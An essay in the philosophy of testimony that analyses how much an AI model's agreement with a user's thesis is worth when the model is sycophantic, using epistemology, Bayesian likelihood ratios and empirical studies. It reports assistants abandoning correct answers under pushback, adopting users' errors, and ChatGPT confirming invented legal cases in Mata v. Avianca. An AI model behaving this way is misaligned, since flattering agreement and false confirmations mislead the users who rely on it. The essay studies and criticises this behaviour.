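Fricker's presumption of competence doesn't extend to the causes of the Reformation, so the user needs some evidence that the assistant is trustworthy, such as a good record on similar questions. But Fricker ties trustworthiness to a particular statement, which matters when an assistant is sycophantic. The assistant may be competent to answer a neutral question about the printing press. If the user first declares that the press was decisive, however, the assistant might agree even if that were false, in which case it fails Fricker's test on the same subject.

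The user needs to know the assistant's *conditional reliability*, which is how often it is right in a given kind of case, especially when the user has already stated a wrong view. Suppose an assistant is right on 60% of questions when the user has suggested a wrong answer, and on 95% of all others. If users suggest a wrong answer to one question in ten, the assistant is right 91.5% of the time overall. A user with a mistaken view gets the 60% rate but can't tell, because they don't know their view is mistaken.

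Fricker notes that generally trustworthy people can become less reliable on a matter in which they are emotionally involved. An assistant can become less reliable when the user is emotionally involved. Monitoring an assistant for insincerity is also harder. Fricker relies on the fact that a speaker's manner often reveals insincerity, but an assistant can write just as fluently when deferring to the user as when reporting a well-established fact.

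Reid's followers reach much the same verdict, because they trust a speaker by default only until they have grounds for doubt. Fricker distinguishes evidence that a speaker is untrustworthy, such as proof of a lie, from grounds that only cancel the hearer's right to presume the speaker trustworthy. Knowing that an assistant tends to agree often provides only the second kind. It gives the user no reason to think their thesis false, so when the assistant praises the thesis, they should treat the question as still open rather than abandon the thesis.

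The two views differ on naive users, who have never heard of sycophancy. On Burge's account, as Graham explains it, hearers are entitled to believe even a reliably insincere speaker if they have no reason to suspect anything is wrong. A naive user who believes an assistant's praise would then be reasonable but unlucky. Fricker would call the same user gullible if they had not assessed the source. Someone judging another person's reliance should therefore consider what that person knew. Ignorance was a better excuse before the publicity about ChatGPT's sycophancy in April 2025 than it is now.

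Burge's default may not cover assistants, though. His normal conditions are those in which humans evolved language and learned to speak, and his argument starts from the idea that an intelligible statement is a sign of a rational source. Philosophers disagree about whether a chatbot is a rational source.

### Testimony or an instrument reading

Most theories of testimony allow only persons to testify. In *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, Freiman (2024) finds three assumptions behind this. A testifier must intend to tell the hearer something, be answerable for its truth, and be the kind of being that others can trust and be betrayed by. If a computer gives false information, we blame the programmer or ourselves. Elizabeth Fricker has called automatic railway station announcements "fake testimony", although she accepts that passengers learn train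 times from them.

Freiman also finds it unsatisfactory to treat an assistant's reply as an instrument reading, because theories of instruments are about signs and indicators, while an assistant produces sentences. He proposes a separate category, *AI-testimony*, for output that meets three conditions. It must state or imply a proposition. An AI must have generated it with no other person directly involved, which excludes a phone reading out a brother's text message. Receiving it must also feel similar to hearing the same thing from a human. Responsibility for the output stays with the people and institutions behind the system.

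*Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) also puts language models outside ordinary testimony. The models learn from text in which people tell each other things, but no speaker in the conversation takes responsibility for what the models produce. Yet *The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) observes that people already treat an AI's factual claims as testimony, checking some of them, looking for corroboration and adjusting their trust to the subject. The two views are compatible, because people can treat a claim as they would a person's word even if nobody takes responsibility for it.

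If an assistant's reply counts as testimony, a follower of Reid may believe it until a reason for doubt appears, whereas if it counts as an instrument reading, the user needs evidence that the instrument works. But this distinction makes little difference to the value of the assistant's approval. A thermometer is useful because its reading depends on the temperature. If the reading drifted toward whatever its owner expected, it would still look accurate to owners who had guessed right, but it would be wrong for everyone else. Similarly, an agreeable assistant's verdict on a thesis depends partly on the opinion the user's message conveys.

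### Competence, sincerity and the needs of the audience

The standard condition for believing a speaker is that they are both competent and sincere. Magnus, in *On trusting chatbots*, takes this condition from the philosopher Miranda Fricker and argues that chatbots can't meet it, because a sincere speaker says what they believe and chatbots have no beliefs in the usual sense. Asking the assistant whether it really means its praise is unlikely to help. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, found that models' statements about their own minds change with how the question is phrased, even after training. That work concerns claims about consciousness, but an assistant that says its praise is sincere is also making a claim about itself, and a user who asks has usually made clear which answer they hope for.

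A framework from 2026 avoids the question of belief. Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026), in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, pair competence with *audience-orientation*, meaning responsiveness to the situation, vulnerabilities and needs of the people who depend on a source. They ask only whether a system's output works as if it had the relevant qualities. From these two components they derive three conditions, and a high score on one can't make up for failure on another:

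- *Epistemic humility*: the system makes the limits of its competence clear in a way the user can act on, and keeps doing so when the user asks for confirmation or questions the answer.
- *Epistemic access*: users can inspect the evidence for a claim, see why the system chose its sources, and contest the result.
- *Resistance to epistemic injustice*: the system doesn't discount what people know because of who they are.

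Karnatak and colleagues give *Mata v. Avianca* as an example of failed humility. In this American lawsuit, two lawyers submitted a filing that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. When others questioned the cases, one lawyer asked ChatGPT whether they were real, and it said they were. Karnatak and colleagues argue that better answers to first questions wouldn't have prevented this if the assistant then dropped its warnings as soon as a user asked for reassurance.

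A sycophantic assistant responds to what users want to hear, not to what they need to hear. These are often the same, so users can be satisfied with such an assistant for a long time. They differ when the user is wrong and doesn't want to be, as when a doctoral student hopes to hear that a chapter is finished but needs to hear that its third argument fails.

Sycophancy can also look like some of the qualities in the framework. An assistant that withdraws its answer at the first objection is easy to contest, one that adopts the user's opinion seems to respect what the user knows, and one that says "You're right, I was mistaken" sounds humble. To exclude this behavior, the framework should also require that an assistant change its answer only when the user has supplied a reason. Karnatak and colleagues come close to this when they say that a system should maintain its stated limitations unless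 new evidence warrants revision, but the same rule should also cover its correct answers.

An assistant that is honest about its limits may disappoint users at first. Karnatak and colleagues describe AVA-AI, an assistant for professionals that declined to answer 40–70% of questions when it could search only about 50 reports. Users saw the refusals as a weakness. After the collection grew to over 4,000 World Bank reports, refusals fell below 10%, and users could read them as judgments about the evidence. A developer guided by early user satisfaction would have had a reason to make the assistant answer anyway.

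### Pritchard's argument that generative AI is untrustworthy

Even an assistant that is usually right may not deserve trust. In the *Synthese* article *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, Pritchard (2026) argues that nobody gains knowledge simply by trusting generative AI, though he accepts that its answers are very likely to be accurate.

Pritchard distinguishes trust in persons from trust in objects. Both involve reliance, or acting or believing on the assumption that a source will perform. But we can rely on a person without trusting them, as when a client relies on a slapdash tax adviser because the adviser's boss checks the work. We feel betrayed when people we trusted let us down, but only disappointed when a car won't start.

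Pritchard argues that an informant deserves personal trust only if they present what they believe to be true. He illustrates this with Jennifer Lackey's example of a creationist schoolteacher who teaches evolution well because her job requires it, though she doesn't believe it. Her pupils can and should rely on her lessons, but a pupil who gave up creationism because of them would feel betrayed on learning what she really thought. According to Pritchard, generative AI can't meet this condition because it mimics human reasoning without understanding what it produces. Its failure to meet the condition is closer to a thermometer's lack of understanding than to lying.

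Pritchard deliberately keeps this condition minimal. He mentions a car salesman who says nothing false but doesn't correct a customer he notices is badly mistaken about the car. That customer would also feel betrayed, which suggests that honest informants must volunteer what the listener has overlooked. A factual sycophant fails in the same way because it chooses truths one-sidedly.

Trust in objects requires *safety*. An outcome is safe if it could not easily have failed to occur. Someone hanging from a penthouse balcony could easily fall, even if they don't, while someone watching television inside is safe. Pritchard imagines a parachute that opens 99% of the time but has a design flaw that makes it nearly fail on every jump. He thinks no one should trust it, even though it is statistically reliable. Skydivers carry a reserve chute so that a single failure can't easily kill them.

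He also thinks knowledge requires safety, meaning that a person who knows something could not easily have been wrong when forming the belief in that way. Suppose you conclude from the odds alone that your lottery ticket has lost. You are almost certainly right, but you don't know it, because you would have been wrong if a few balls had fallen differently. If you read the result in a respected newspaper, you do know, because the newspaper takes great care to print the right numbers.

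Pritchard argues that generative AI resembles the flawed parachute. It sometimes invents facts and sources ("hallucinations"), and image models can describe one picture correctly but fail completely on another that looks identical to a person. He attributes such failures to what Johan Fredrikzon has called "epistemic indifference", meaning that generative AI is neither trying to get things right, as a mistaken expert is, nor trying to mislead, as a liar is. Its training makes accurate answers the default, but it can easily produce false ones in surprising places. Users can still gain knowledge with its help if they check what it tells them, because they are then no longer relying on its word alone.

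### How well the argument holds up

Part of Pritchard's evidence that models are indifferent to the truth is that they usually retract a false statement as soon as a user points out the error, whereas a confused informant would presumably defend it and a deceiver would double down. He gives no figures for this, and the evidence on sycophancy undermines the inference. In experiments by Sharma and colleagues, assistants also apologized for correct answers, and sometimes replaced them, when a user objected without giving a reason. If a model gives in whether its answer was true or false, its retractions are evidence of how it responds to objections, but little evidence of how it arrived at the answer. People also withdraw true statements under pressure from an employer or a crowd, and we don't conclude that they never cared about the truth. Models also don't always retract falsehoods. In *Mata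 v. Avianca*, when the lawyer asked ChatGPT about the cases it had invented, it answered that they were real, which was presumably what he wanted to hear.

Retractions of true answers support Pritchard's conclusion better than retractions of false ones. A user could easily have come away with a wrong answer if their doubt can overturn a correct one, or if a mistaken guess in their question would have changed the reply. Approval of a user's own thesis is even less safe. A beginner who took the thesis from a video could easily have watched a different video and received approval for the opposite view. A historian with years of archival research could less easily have held the opposite view, so their belief may be safe, but not because the assistant approved it.

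The premise that models only mimic reasoning is more controversial. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) agrees with Pritchard. It argues that language models have no mechanism for forming, holding or revising beliefs, and that they distinguish likely from unlikely continuations of a text rather than true statements from false ones. Pritchard acknowledges some dissent. Magnus, who largely shares his view, describes an experiment that counts against the simplest version of it. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a model only on recorded moves from the board game Othello and found compelling evidence that it had formed an internal representation of the board. Magnus replies that a chatbot also learns from discussions of the game's history and of Shakespeare's play, which could mislead it during a game.

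In 2026, AI models have proved mathematical theorems that no human had proved, and computers have checked many of the proofs. The models had no existing proof to copy, and a text that merely resembled a proof would have failed the check. Mimicry can't explain this success unless the term includes getting the steps of a new argument right, in which case it no longer contrasts with reasoning. The proofs don't settle whether such a model understands or believes anything, so a defender of Pritchard can still say that it reasons without doing either.

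His verdict on personal trust may hold for sycophancy whether or not models have beliefs. If they have none, they fail his condition for the reason he gives. If they have something like beliefs, a model that answers a neutral question correctly and later endorses a user's wrong answer is probably asserting something it doesn't believe. Its assertion is also false, unlike what the creationist teacher told her pupils.

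The argument from safety doesn't depend on the premise about mimicry, because it concerns only how easily a source could have been wrong. A thermometer can be safe without thinking, and a brilliant mathematician who can't bear to disappoint students is not a safe judge of their work. The argument does require evidence about when a source could easily be wrong, which varies with the question.

Reliabilism, a theory associated with Alvin Goldman, holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that reliably produces true beliefs. Burge's account is similar in one respect. According to *Testimony and the Scope of the Apriori* (Graham, 2018), Burge thinks knowledge depends on an ability's being reliable in normal conditions, and people don't have to show that it is reliable before using it. On such a view, someone could learn a date from an assistant without being able to say why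 the assistant gets dates right.

The reliabilist can add that Pritchard's standard may exclude too much. Experts misremember and newspapers misprint, so if occasional errors made a source unsafe, people could learn very little from one another. Pritchard would answer that a respected newspaper could not easily misprint a lottery result, whereas a chatbot could always easily be wrong. Pritchard treats generative AI as a single source with a single degree of safety, but its safety may vary with the question. When an assistant gives the year of a famous book, which thousands of texts repeat, an error may be as remote as a misprint in the lottery results.

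The lottery example shows the limits of this reply. A belief based on the odds is right far more than 99% of the time and still isn't knowledge, so a high success rate isn't enough. Pritchard notes that some philosophers understand reliability as more than statistical, in a way that may entail safety, though he doubts that they succeed. A narrower conclusion than his is more defensible, namely that trusting an assistant can give knowledge on questions where it couldn't easily be wrong and its answer wouldn't change with the user's opinion. On the merits of the user's own thesis, a sycophantic assistant is neither safe nor reliable, so the reliabilist and Pritchard should both reject its word.

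### Five ways of checking a source

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes trust as an unquestioning attitude, "a disposition against deliberating", which people can take toward objects as well as other people. People often start to deliberate when a reply conflicts with what they believe, so an agreeable assistant encourages this attitude. Magnus, who discusses Nguyen's account, argues that users should believe a chatbot only after reflection, if at all. He considers five methods that people use to judge claims they find online and concludes that many of them do not work well on chatbots. His examples date from 2023, and assistants have since become more accurate. But sycophancy interferes with each method in a different way, even on subjects where the assistant is usually accurate.

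The first method is to ask whether the source is an authority. Magnus says a chatbot can't be one, because it has a model of how people talk and no model of the world. This argument depends on much the same disputed premise as Pritchard's claim about mimicry, and a user could reasonably give some weight to an assistant's test results. But sycophancy makes those results a less reliable guide to the verdict the user receives. Similarly, a reputation that a doctor earned by examining patients would be no guide to the next diagnosis if the doctor had begun to confirm whatever patients suspected.

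Assistants can also seem more credible by citing sources. Karnatak and colleagues report a study by Magesh and colleagues of three legal research tools that link their answers to sources. The tools gave hallucinated answers to between 17% and 33% of queries, sometimes by citing a real source that didn't support the claim. A user could catch that error by reading the cited source, but a factual sycophant's citations would all support its claims. The user would have to find out which sources it had left out.

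People also judge a source by its style. Someone who writes like a physicist has usually learned some physics, but Magnus points out that this inference fails for chatbots, which can write like an expert about anything. An agreeable assistant also applies that style to the user's own opinions. A hunch about the printing press sounds better supported once the assistant has restated it in the language of a journal article, with phrases like "structural preconditions".

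Users can also judge whether the claim itself is plausible. When Magnus asked ChatGPT about the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis, it replied that the thesis was named after William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis. Even someone who has never heard of the thesis can see that this is wrong, because the names don't match. Magnus concludes that users can reject absurd answers but shouldn't accept an answer because it sounds plausible. Sycophancy undermines even the rejection of errors, because when an assistant adopts a user's mistake, the mistake will sound plausible to that user, who already believes it.

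A user may instead test the assistant on questions whose answers they know and then trust it on others. Magnus calls this calibration, a word that more often means the match between confidence and accuracy. It works with a human expert because the expert's knowledge is unlikely to end exactly where the user's does. ChatGPT, however, could answer well about inductive risk, a widely discussed topic, and then give terrible answers about the closely related James–Rudner–Douglas thesis. When asked about the thesis without the earlier questions on inductive risk, it had said that it had no information. Sycophancy can also spoil the test, because an assistant that always agrees will get a perfect score if the user's questions reveal the answers they expect and those answers are correct. The test measures conditional reliability only if the user suggests a wrong answer in some of the questions.

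Magnus's last method is to consult several sources and believe only what more than one of them reports. He thinks that asking several chatbots, or the same one several times, is little better than asking once. A second source adds safety only if it doesn't fail for the same reason as the first. Two models may not invent the same false date, so he is too pessimistic about simple factual errors. But he is right about sycophancy whenever the user pastes the same message, with the same opinion in it, into each chatbot.

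Magnus also asks why someone who will consult traditional sources anyway should bother with a chatbot. The question is fair when the user wants to check a date or a quotation. But traditional sources won't contain a review of a thesis the user has just thought of, and if no colleague is available to read it, the assistant's opinion may be the only one they can get.

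## Working out how much an assistant's agreement is worth

When an assistant approves a thesis, the user has to decide how much more confident to become. The assistant's overall accuracy is a poor guide. Suppose 1,000 users each state a view, and 900 of them are right. An impartial assistant that judges 90% of true views and 90% of false views correctly endorses 810 of the true ones and rejects 90 of the false ones, giving 900 correct verdicts. An agreeable assistant automatically agrees with the user 60% of the time and otherwise judges as well as the impartial one. It endorses 864 of the true views and rejects only 36 of the false ones, so it also gives 900 correct verdicts.

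Both assistants are right 90% of the time overall. But when the user is mistaken, the impartial assistant is still right 90% of the time, while the agreeable one is right only 36% of the time. The agreeable assistant also endorses more true views than the impartial one, so its overall accuracy stays high as long as most users are right.

### Which cases to count

A real assistant's accuracy may fall much less than this when a user is wrong. In *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) asked three models 12,165 yes-or-no questions from Chinese web searches, with and without a line such as "I believe the answer is No". Stating a wrong belief lowered accuracy by at most 5.2 percentage points, but the effect was larger on some groups of questions. DeepSeek, with its reasoning mode off, switched to the user's error on 12.1% of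 the questions it had first answered correctly. Qwen, with reasoning on, adopted the user's error on 56.1% of the questions it had first called uncertain.

The user's argument also affects how much an assistant's agreement is worth. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) describes a test in which researchers added a wrong answer and a justification for it to each exercise. When the justification came from a real mistake by another model, accuracy fell by an average of 34% relative to its original level. With two other kinds of justification, it fell by 11% and 7%. A user who argues well for a false thesis may therefore get a less reliable verdict than one who merely states it.

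Philosophers call a version of this difficulty the *generality problem*, which Earl Conee and Richard Feldman used to argue against reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. A reliabilist has to say which process that was. When an assistant approves a thesis about the printing press, its reply can be classed with all its replies, with its replies about history, or with its replies to users who have already stated an opinion. Each class has its own success rate. The narrowest class contains only this one reply, so its rate is either 100% or 0%. Juan Comesaña has proposed that the evidence behind a belief should determine the class. For this user, the evidence is approval that the assistant gave after the user had stated an opinion.

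Hans Reichenbach advised basing a probability on the narrowest class of cases for which there are reliable statistics. This isn't a general solution, but it can be enough for someone who only needs to decide how far to rely on an assistant. Whether the user has stated a view is a good feature to include when defining the class, because it affects the assistant's answers and the user can observe it. Whether that view is wrong matters even more, but the user can't observe that. They can still consider how often the assistant would agree if they were right, how often if they were wrong, and how much those rates differ.

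### The likelihood ratio of an agreement

Let π be the sycophancy rate, the probability that the assistant agrees regardless of the truth. The rest of the time it judges the claim on its merits, endorsing true claims at rate a and false claims at rate b. It can therefore agree in two ways, and the probabilities add up:

P(agrees | claim true) = π + (1 − π)a

P(agrees | claim false) = π + (1 − π)b

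The likelihood ratio of an agreement is the first line divided by the second:

(π + (1 − π)a) / (π + (1 − π)b)

With a = 0.9 and b = 0.1, as for the two assistants above, the ratio is 0.9/0.1 = 9 if π = 0. A user who thought the claim was equally likely to be true or false should then be 90% confident in it. If π = 0.6, the ratio is 0.96/0.64 = 1.5, and the same user should be only 60% confident.

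| Sycophancy rate π | Likelihood ratio of an agreement | Probability of the claim after an agreement, from 50% | How often the assistant objects to a false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 90% | 90% |
| 0.1 | 4.8 | 83% | 81% |
| 0.3 | 2.5 | 72% | 63% |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 60% | 36% |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 52% | 9% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | never |

Even a little sycophancy makes an assistant's agreement much weaker evidence. At π = 0.1 the ratio drops from 9 to 4.8, because the assistant now endorses 19% of false claims instead of 10%. Greater competence can't make up for this. The numerator is never more than 1 and the denominator is never less than π, so an agreement can't multiply the odds by more than 1/π. If an assistant judges 99% of claims correctly, its agreement has a ratio of 99 when it is impartial but only 1.65 when π = 0.6, hardly better than the weaker model's 1.5.

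A naive user doesn't make this allowance. Suppose they submit 100 theses, of which 50 are true, to the assistant with π = 0.6. It approves 80 of them, 48 true and 32 false. A user who knows the value of π would have 60% confidence in each approved thesis, which matches the share that are true. The naive user has 90% confidence in each and so expects 72 of the 80 to be true.

The value of 0.6 has only a loose basis in measurement. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) uses the same π and gives an order-of-magnitude estimate of 50% to 70%, citing the SycEval test. Since SycEval tests replies to pushback and counts some justified corrections as sycophancy, the figure is probably too high for a current model's first opinion of a thesis.

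The Meta study of 14 models comes closer to measuring the denominator. On average, the models agreed inappropriately 34.2% of the time when messages discouraged disagreement and 14.0% of the time when messages invited it. If we assume the models endorsed 95% of true claims, the ratios would be about 2.8 and 6.8, respectively. Those messages were not typical of ordinary use, so users who want π for their own assistant have to test it.

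The formula also assumes that π doesn't depend on what the assistant would otherwise have said. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) makes the same assumption in a similar model. The Qwen results suggest that the assumption is too simple, since Qwen gave in far more often when it had been unsure. A user can still apply the formula, but needs a separate π for each kind of question. For a contested thesis about the Reformation, π is probably higher than a test on settled facts would indicate.

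### What an objection is worth

An assistant that agrees regardless with probability π can object only when it judges the claim on its merits, so it objects to a true claim with probability (1 − π)(1 − a) and to a false one with probability (1 − π)(1 − b). The factor (1 − π) cancels in the likelihood ratio, which is (1 − a)/(1 − b) = 0.1/0.9, or 1 to 9. An objection therefore lowers the user's confidence from 50% to 10% at any π below 1. Sycophancy does make objections rarer, and at π = 0.6 the assistant objects to only 36% of false claims.

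Readers of medical research already treat sponsored studies in much this way. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs. Of the reports sponsored by nonprofit organizations, 38% had unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Companies may test more promising drugs, so bias may not explain the whole gap. Still, when a company-sponsored report is unfavorable to the company's own drug, bias toward the sponsor is unlikely to be the reason.

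The result doesn't hold if the assistant also objects regardless of the thesis's quality. Some assistants add a token criticism to almost everything, perhaps because it makes a review look balanced. An assistant that always objects is as uninformative as one that always agrees, because the user could have predicted the verdict without submitting the thesis.

A user who orders an assistant to attack everything may create this problem. Suppose the assistant now objects with probability 0.6 whatever the claim, and otherwise judges as before. It objects to 96% of false claims and 64% of true ones, so an objection lowers the user's confidence in a claim only from 50% to 40%. Its approval is again nine times as likely for a true claim as for a false one. The user can still check the argument in each objection, but the fact that the assistant objected is only weak evidence against the claim.

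Many replies neither agree nor object. When Liu and colleagues stated a wrong belief, DeepSeek with reasoning off changed its answer to "uncertain" on 18.4% of the questions it had first answered correctly. If an assistant hedges more often when users are wrong than when they are right, "it depends" is mild evidence against the user's view.

### Goldman's non-discriminating reflector

Alvin Goldman reached a similar result about human experts in 2001. He asked whether a novice who hears two experts disagree should side with the one more experts support. In one of his examples, a guru has followers who believe whatever the guru believes. The followers are exactly as reliable as the guru because they hold the same opinions, but a novice who has heard the guru learns nothing more from hearing them.

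Goldman shows why with Bayes' rule. Let X stand for one person's believing H, and Y for a second person's believing it. The likelihood ratio of both beliefs together is

[P(X | H) × P(Y | X and H)] / [P(X | not H) × P(Y | X and not H)]

A blind follower is certain to believe H once the guru does, so both terms for Y equal 1 and cancel. They also cancel if Y follows X only 80% or 40% of the time, as long as Y is equally likely to do so whether H is true or false. Goldman calls such a person a *non-discriminating reflector* of X. An assistant that rejected one in five theses at random would still be a non-discriminating reflector, even though it might seem independent.

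If X is the user and Y the assistant, the two terms for Y form the likelihood ratio worked out above. When π = 1, the assistant only reflects the user's view. When π is below 1, the assistant is more likely to agree with a true belief than a false one, which meets Goldman's requirement of partial independence. Users have already counted their own reasons before they ask, so the only evidence they can gain from the reply is what this ratio measures.

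John Pollock suggested to Goldman that a novice with no evidence either way may assume that one expert's opinion doesn't influence another's. Goldman answered that people in the same field very often influence each other or learn from the same third party, so the assumption is a poor default. It is an even worse default for an assistant's agreement with a user, because the assistant usually reads the user's opinion in the same message as the question.

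David Coady argues that followers can add evidence if they choose their leader well. If ten students compare several teachers and all pick the same one, outsiders have some reason to trust that teacher. Goldman's calculation leaves this out because it treats the leader's reliability as already known. Coady's reply works for students, but not for a sycophantic assistant, which agrees with whoever is typing rather than choosing whom to follow.

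Jennifer Lackey objects that a belief can depend on someone else's and still add support for a claim, if the person who adopted it was alert to signs of error and would have rejected a bad claim. Goldman allows for this when he describes someone who hears another person's reasons, looks for objections that person never considered, and finds that they fail. An assistant can do the same with a user's argument, even though it has read the argument first. Its approval has value to the extent that it would have rejected a bad argument.

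How much the user gains also depends on what they already know. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) proves that when someone combines an AI signal with their own information, the signal can add anything from nothing to far more than it would be worth alone. It adds nothing if they already have the same signal, and more than it would be worth alone if noise distorts the signal and they know what that noise is. Similarly, a user who could tell which of an agreeable assistant's approvals were automatic could ignore those, and the rest would again have a ratio of 9.

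### Independence in the debate on peer disagreement

Philosophers have also asked how people should respond when an *epistemic peer*, someone equally well informed and equally capable, disagrees with them. In an example from David Christensen, two friends with equally good records at mental arithmetic divide a restaurant bill in their heads, and one gets $43 each while the other gets $45. Christensen thinks both should become much less confident, since neither can dismiss the other's answer just because it differs from their own. Under his principle of Independence, people judging how far to trust another opinion on a question should set aside the reasoning behind their own.

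Adam Elga similarly holds that the weight an adviser deserves depends on how likely one would have thought them to be right, given the circumstances, before working through the disputed question. He points out that it would be absurd to conclude that one is a better judge than a friend merely by counting every disagreement as the friend's mistake.

Independence in this sense concerns how a person assesses a source, while Goldman's sense concerns how one source's opinion depends on another's. An agreeable assistant raises both issues. A user who decides that the assistant must be a good judge because it saw the merit of their thesis is reasoning in a circle, since they are assuming the thesis is right in order to trust the assistant's agreement with it. If they also count each agreement as a correct judgment, the assistant will soon seem almost infallible. Christensen's principle rules out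 this reasoning, and it also rules out dismissing an objection only because it contradicts the thesis.

Thomas Kelly thinks Christensen and Elga give too little weight to the original evidence. If the friend who got $43 added correctly, the bill supports that answer, and that friend can reasonably remain more confident than the one who made a mistake. On Kelly's view, a historian with strong archival evidence can stay as confident as that evidence warrants, even while giving the assistant's approval no weight. Kelly also holds that a large group whose members have influenced one another may provide less evidence than a few people who reached the same view independently.

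Lackey argues that people may sometimes keep their view when a peer disagrees. If a peer denies that two and two make four, something has probably gone wrong with the peer, and people usually know more about their own sobriety and sincerity than about a peer's. Extreme agreement can also be a sign of malfunction, as when an assistant praises an absurd thesis, but the user who proposed the thesis is unlikely to find it absurd. All four philosophers can accept that agreement supports a belief only to the extent that the agreement would have been less likely if the belief were false.

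### Counting repeated agreements

Users often return to the same thesis many times in one conversation, and an assistant may agree each time. If ten agreements were independent and each had a likelihood ratio of 1.5, they would multiply the odds by about 58 and raise the user's confidence from 50% to 98%. A naive user who gave each agreement a ratio of 9 would multiply the odds by about 3.5 billion.

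But the ten agreements aren't independent. The assistant continues a text in which it has already approved the thesis, for the same user and usually on the same evidence. Whatever led it to agree the first time is still present, so it is almost as likely to agree again if the thesis is false as if it is true. If all ten agreements have the same cause, together they multiply the odds by 1.5, as one agreement would, and the user should still be only 60% confident. A later reply adds evidence if the user has supplied something new that the assistant might have rejected. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes a related mistake that can compound as a conversation goes on, in which users treat examples the assistant chose to fit their hypothesis as independent evidence.

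Starting a new conversation each time removes the influence of earlier replies but not the model's biases. In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) analyzed data in which GPT-4.1 models answered each question 50 times. On a set of hard science questions, the most common answer was wrong in 42% to 60% of cases. A consistent bias toward a particular wrong option would account for 81% to 93% of the agreement on wrong answers. Strong agreement was still somewhat more common among right answers, so Zhang and colleagues call it "graded evidence, not certification".

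Agreement between assistants from different companies is weaker evidence than it would be if they made mistakes independently. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more errors. More accurate models did too, even when they came from different companies and had different designs, which suggests that the problem may grow as models improve.

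Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro estimate probabilities for 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Taken at face value, this means that averaging all three reduces error about as much as averaging 1.2 independent forecasts. But the measure exaggerates the overlap between the models, because Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors even if they had no sources in common.

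A majority vote among many models can even do worse than one good model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of test questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. But at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so a lone dissenter is worth hearing, even though the user can't tell in advance which dissenter to believe.

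How much a second assistant's agreement is worth can depend heavily on which assistant the user chooses. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when at least one of them is wrong. In four example pairs, the rate ranged from 2.1% to 46.5%.

Asking models to reconsider a shared answer in light of evidence against it can be more informative than asking another model the same question. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) took medical questions that several models had answered unanimously, searched for material that might contradict the answer, and asked the models to reconsider. They abandoned 14.0% to 26.5% of wrong answers and 3.3% to 5.5% of correct ones, so they were between 2.5 and 8 times as likely to change an answer if it was wrong. But they also kept most of their wrong answers,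 so keeping an answer was only weak evidence that it was correct, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.1 to 1.3.

These studies concern errors that models share, and none measures sycophancy. When a user pastes the same opinionated message into several assistants, the message also pushes them all toward agreement.

### Prendergast's model of "yes men"

Agreement can be uninformative even when nobody intends to flatter. In *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993), the economist Canice Prendergast argues that when a company evaluates workers subjectively, its need to make them work hard gives them an incentive to conform to their supervisor's opinion.

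*Why Yes Men*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, explains the basic model. A boss has a rough estimate of some quantity, such as the best size for a new warehouse, and an employee can work to get a better one. If nobody will learn the true answer, the boss can check the employee's report only against the boss's own estimate, and so pays more the closer the two are.

Suppose the employee's research points to 100 and the boss privately thinks 80. An employee who knows nothing about the boss's estimate can only assume that the boss is also aiming at the truth. The best way to match that estimate is to do careful research and report 100, so paying for a match rewards both effort and honesty. But once the employee learns that the boss thinks 80, the most profitable report is 80. A vaguer hint would lead to a report between 80 and 100. The boss takes the 80 as confirmation from someone who has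 done the research.

Prendergast concludes that a company may do better not to tie pay to such evaluations, because honest reports can be worth more than the extra effort the incentive would produce. *Dysmemic Pressure* (2025), a later paper on how organizations process information, stresses that on this account the same employee would be honest under a different pay scheme, so being a yes man is not a character flaw.

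Training on human ratings has a similar structure when raters can't check the answers. Users often state their beliefs in their messages, so the assistant doesn't have to guess them. Sharma and colleagues found that raters also reward truthfulness, so the parallel is incomplete. An assistant also receives no wages. Instead, training adjusts it toward whatever earned high ratings, whether or not it has any aim of its own.

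In the model, a boss who wants honest reports should hide their opinion until the employee has finished. The Overcoming Bias post objects that bosses with yes men usually make their opinions clear. It suggests that these bosses may want to display dominance, or that their own superiors judge them by whether their subordinates agree with them. Some users may have a similar motive. For example, a student who wants an approving reply to show a supervisor has no reason to hide which answer they hope for.

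Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, reply to Prendergast that paying for information doesn't have to produce conformity, because a well-designed contract can make a worker both put in the effort and report truthfully. Mytsyk and colleagues looked for a comparable reward for training language models, one that discourages sycophancy without anyone supplying the correct answers.

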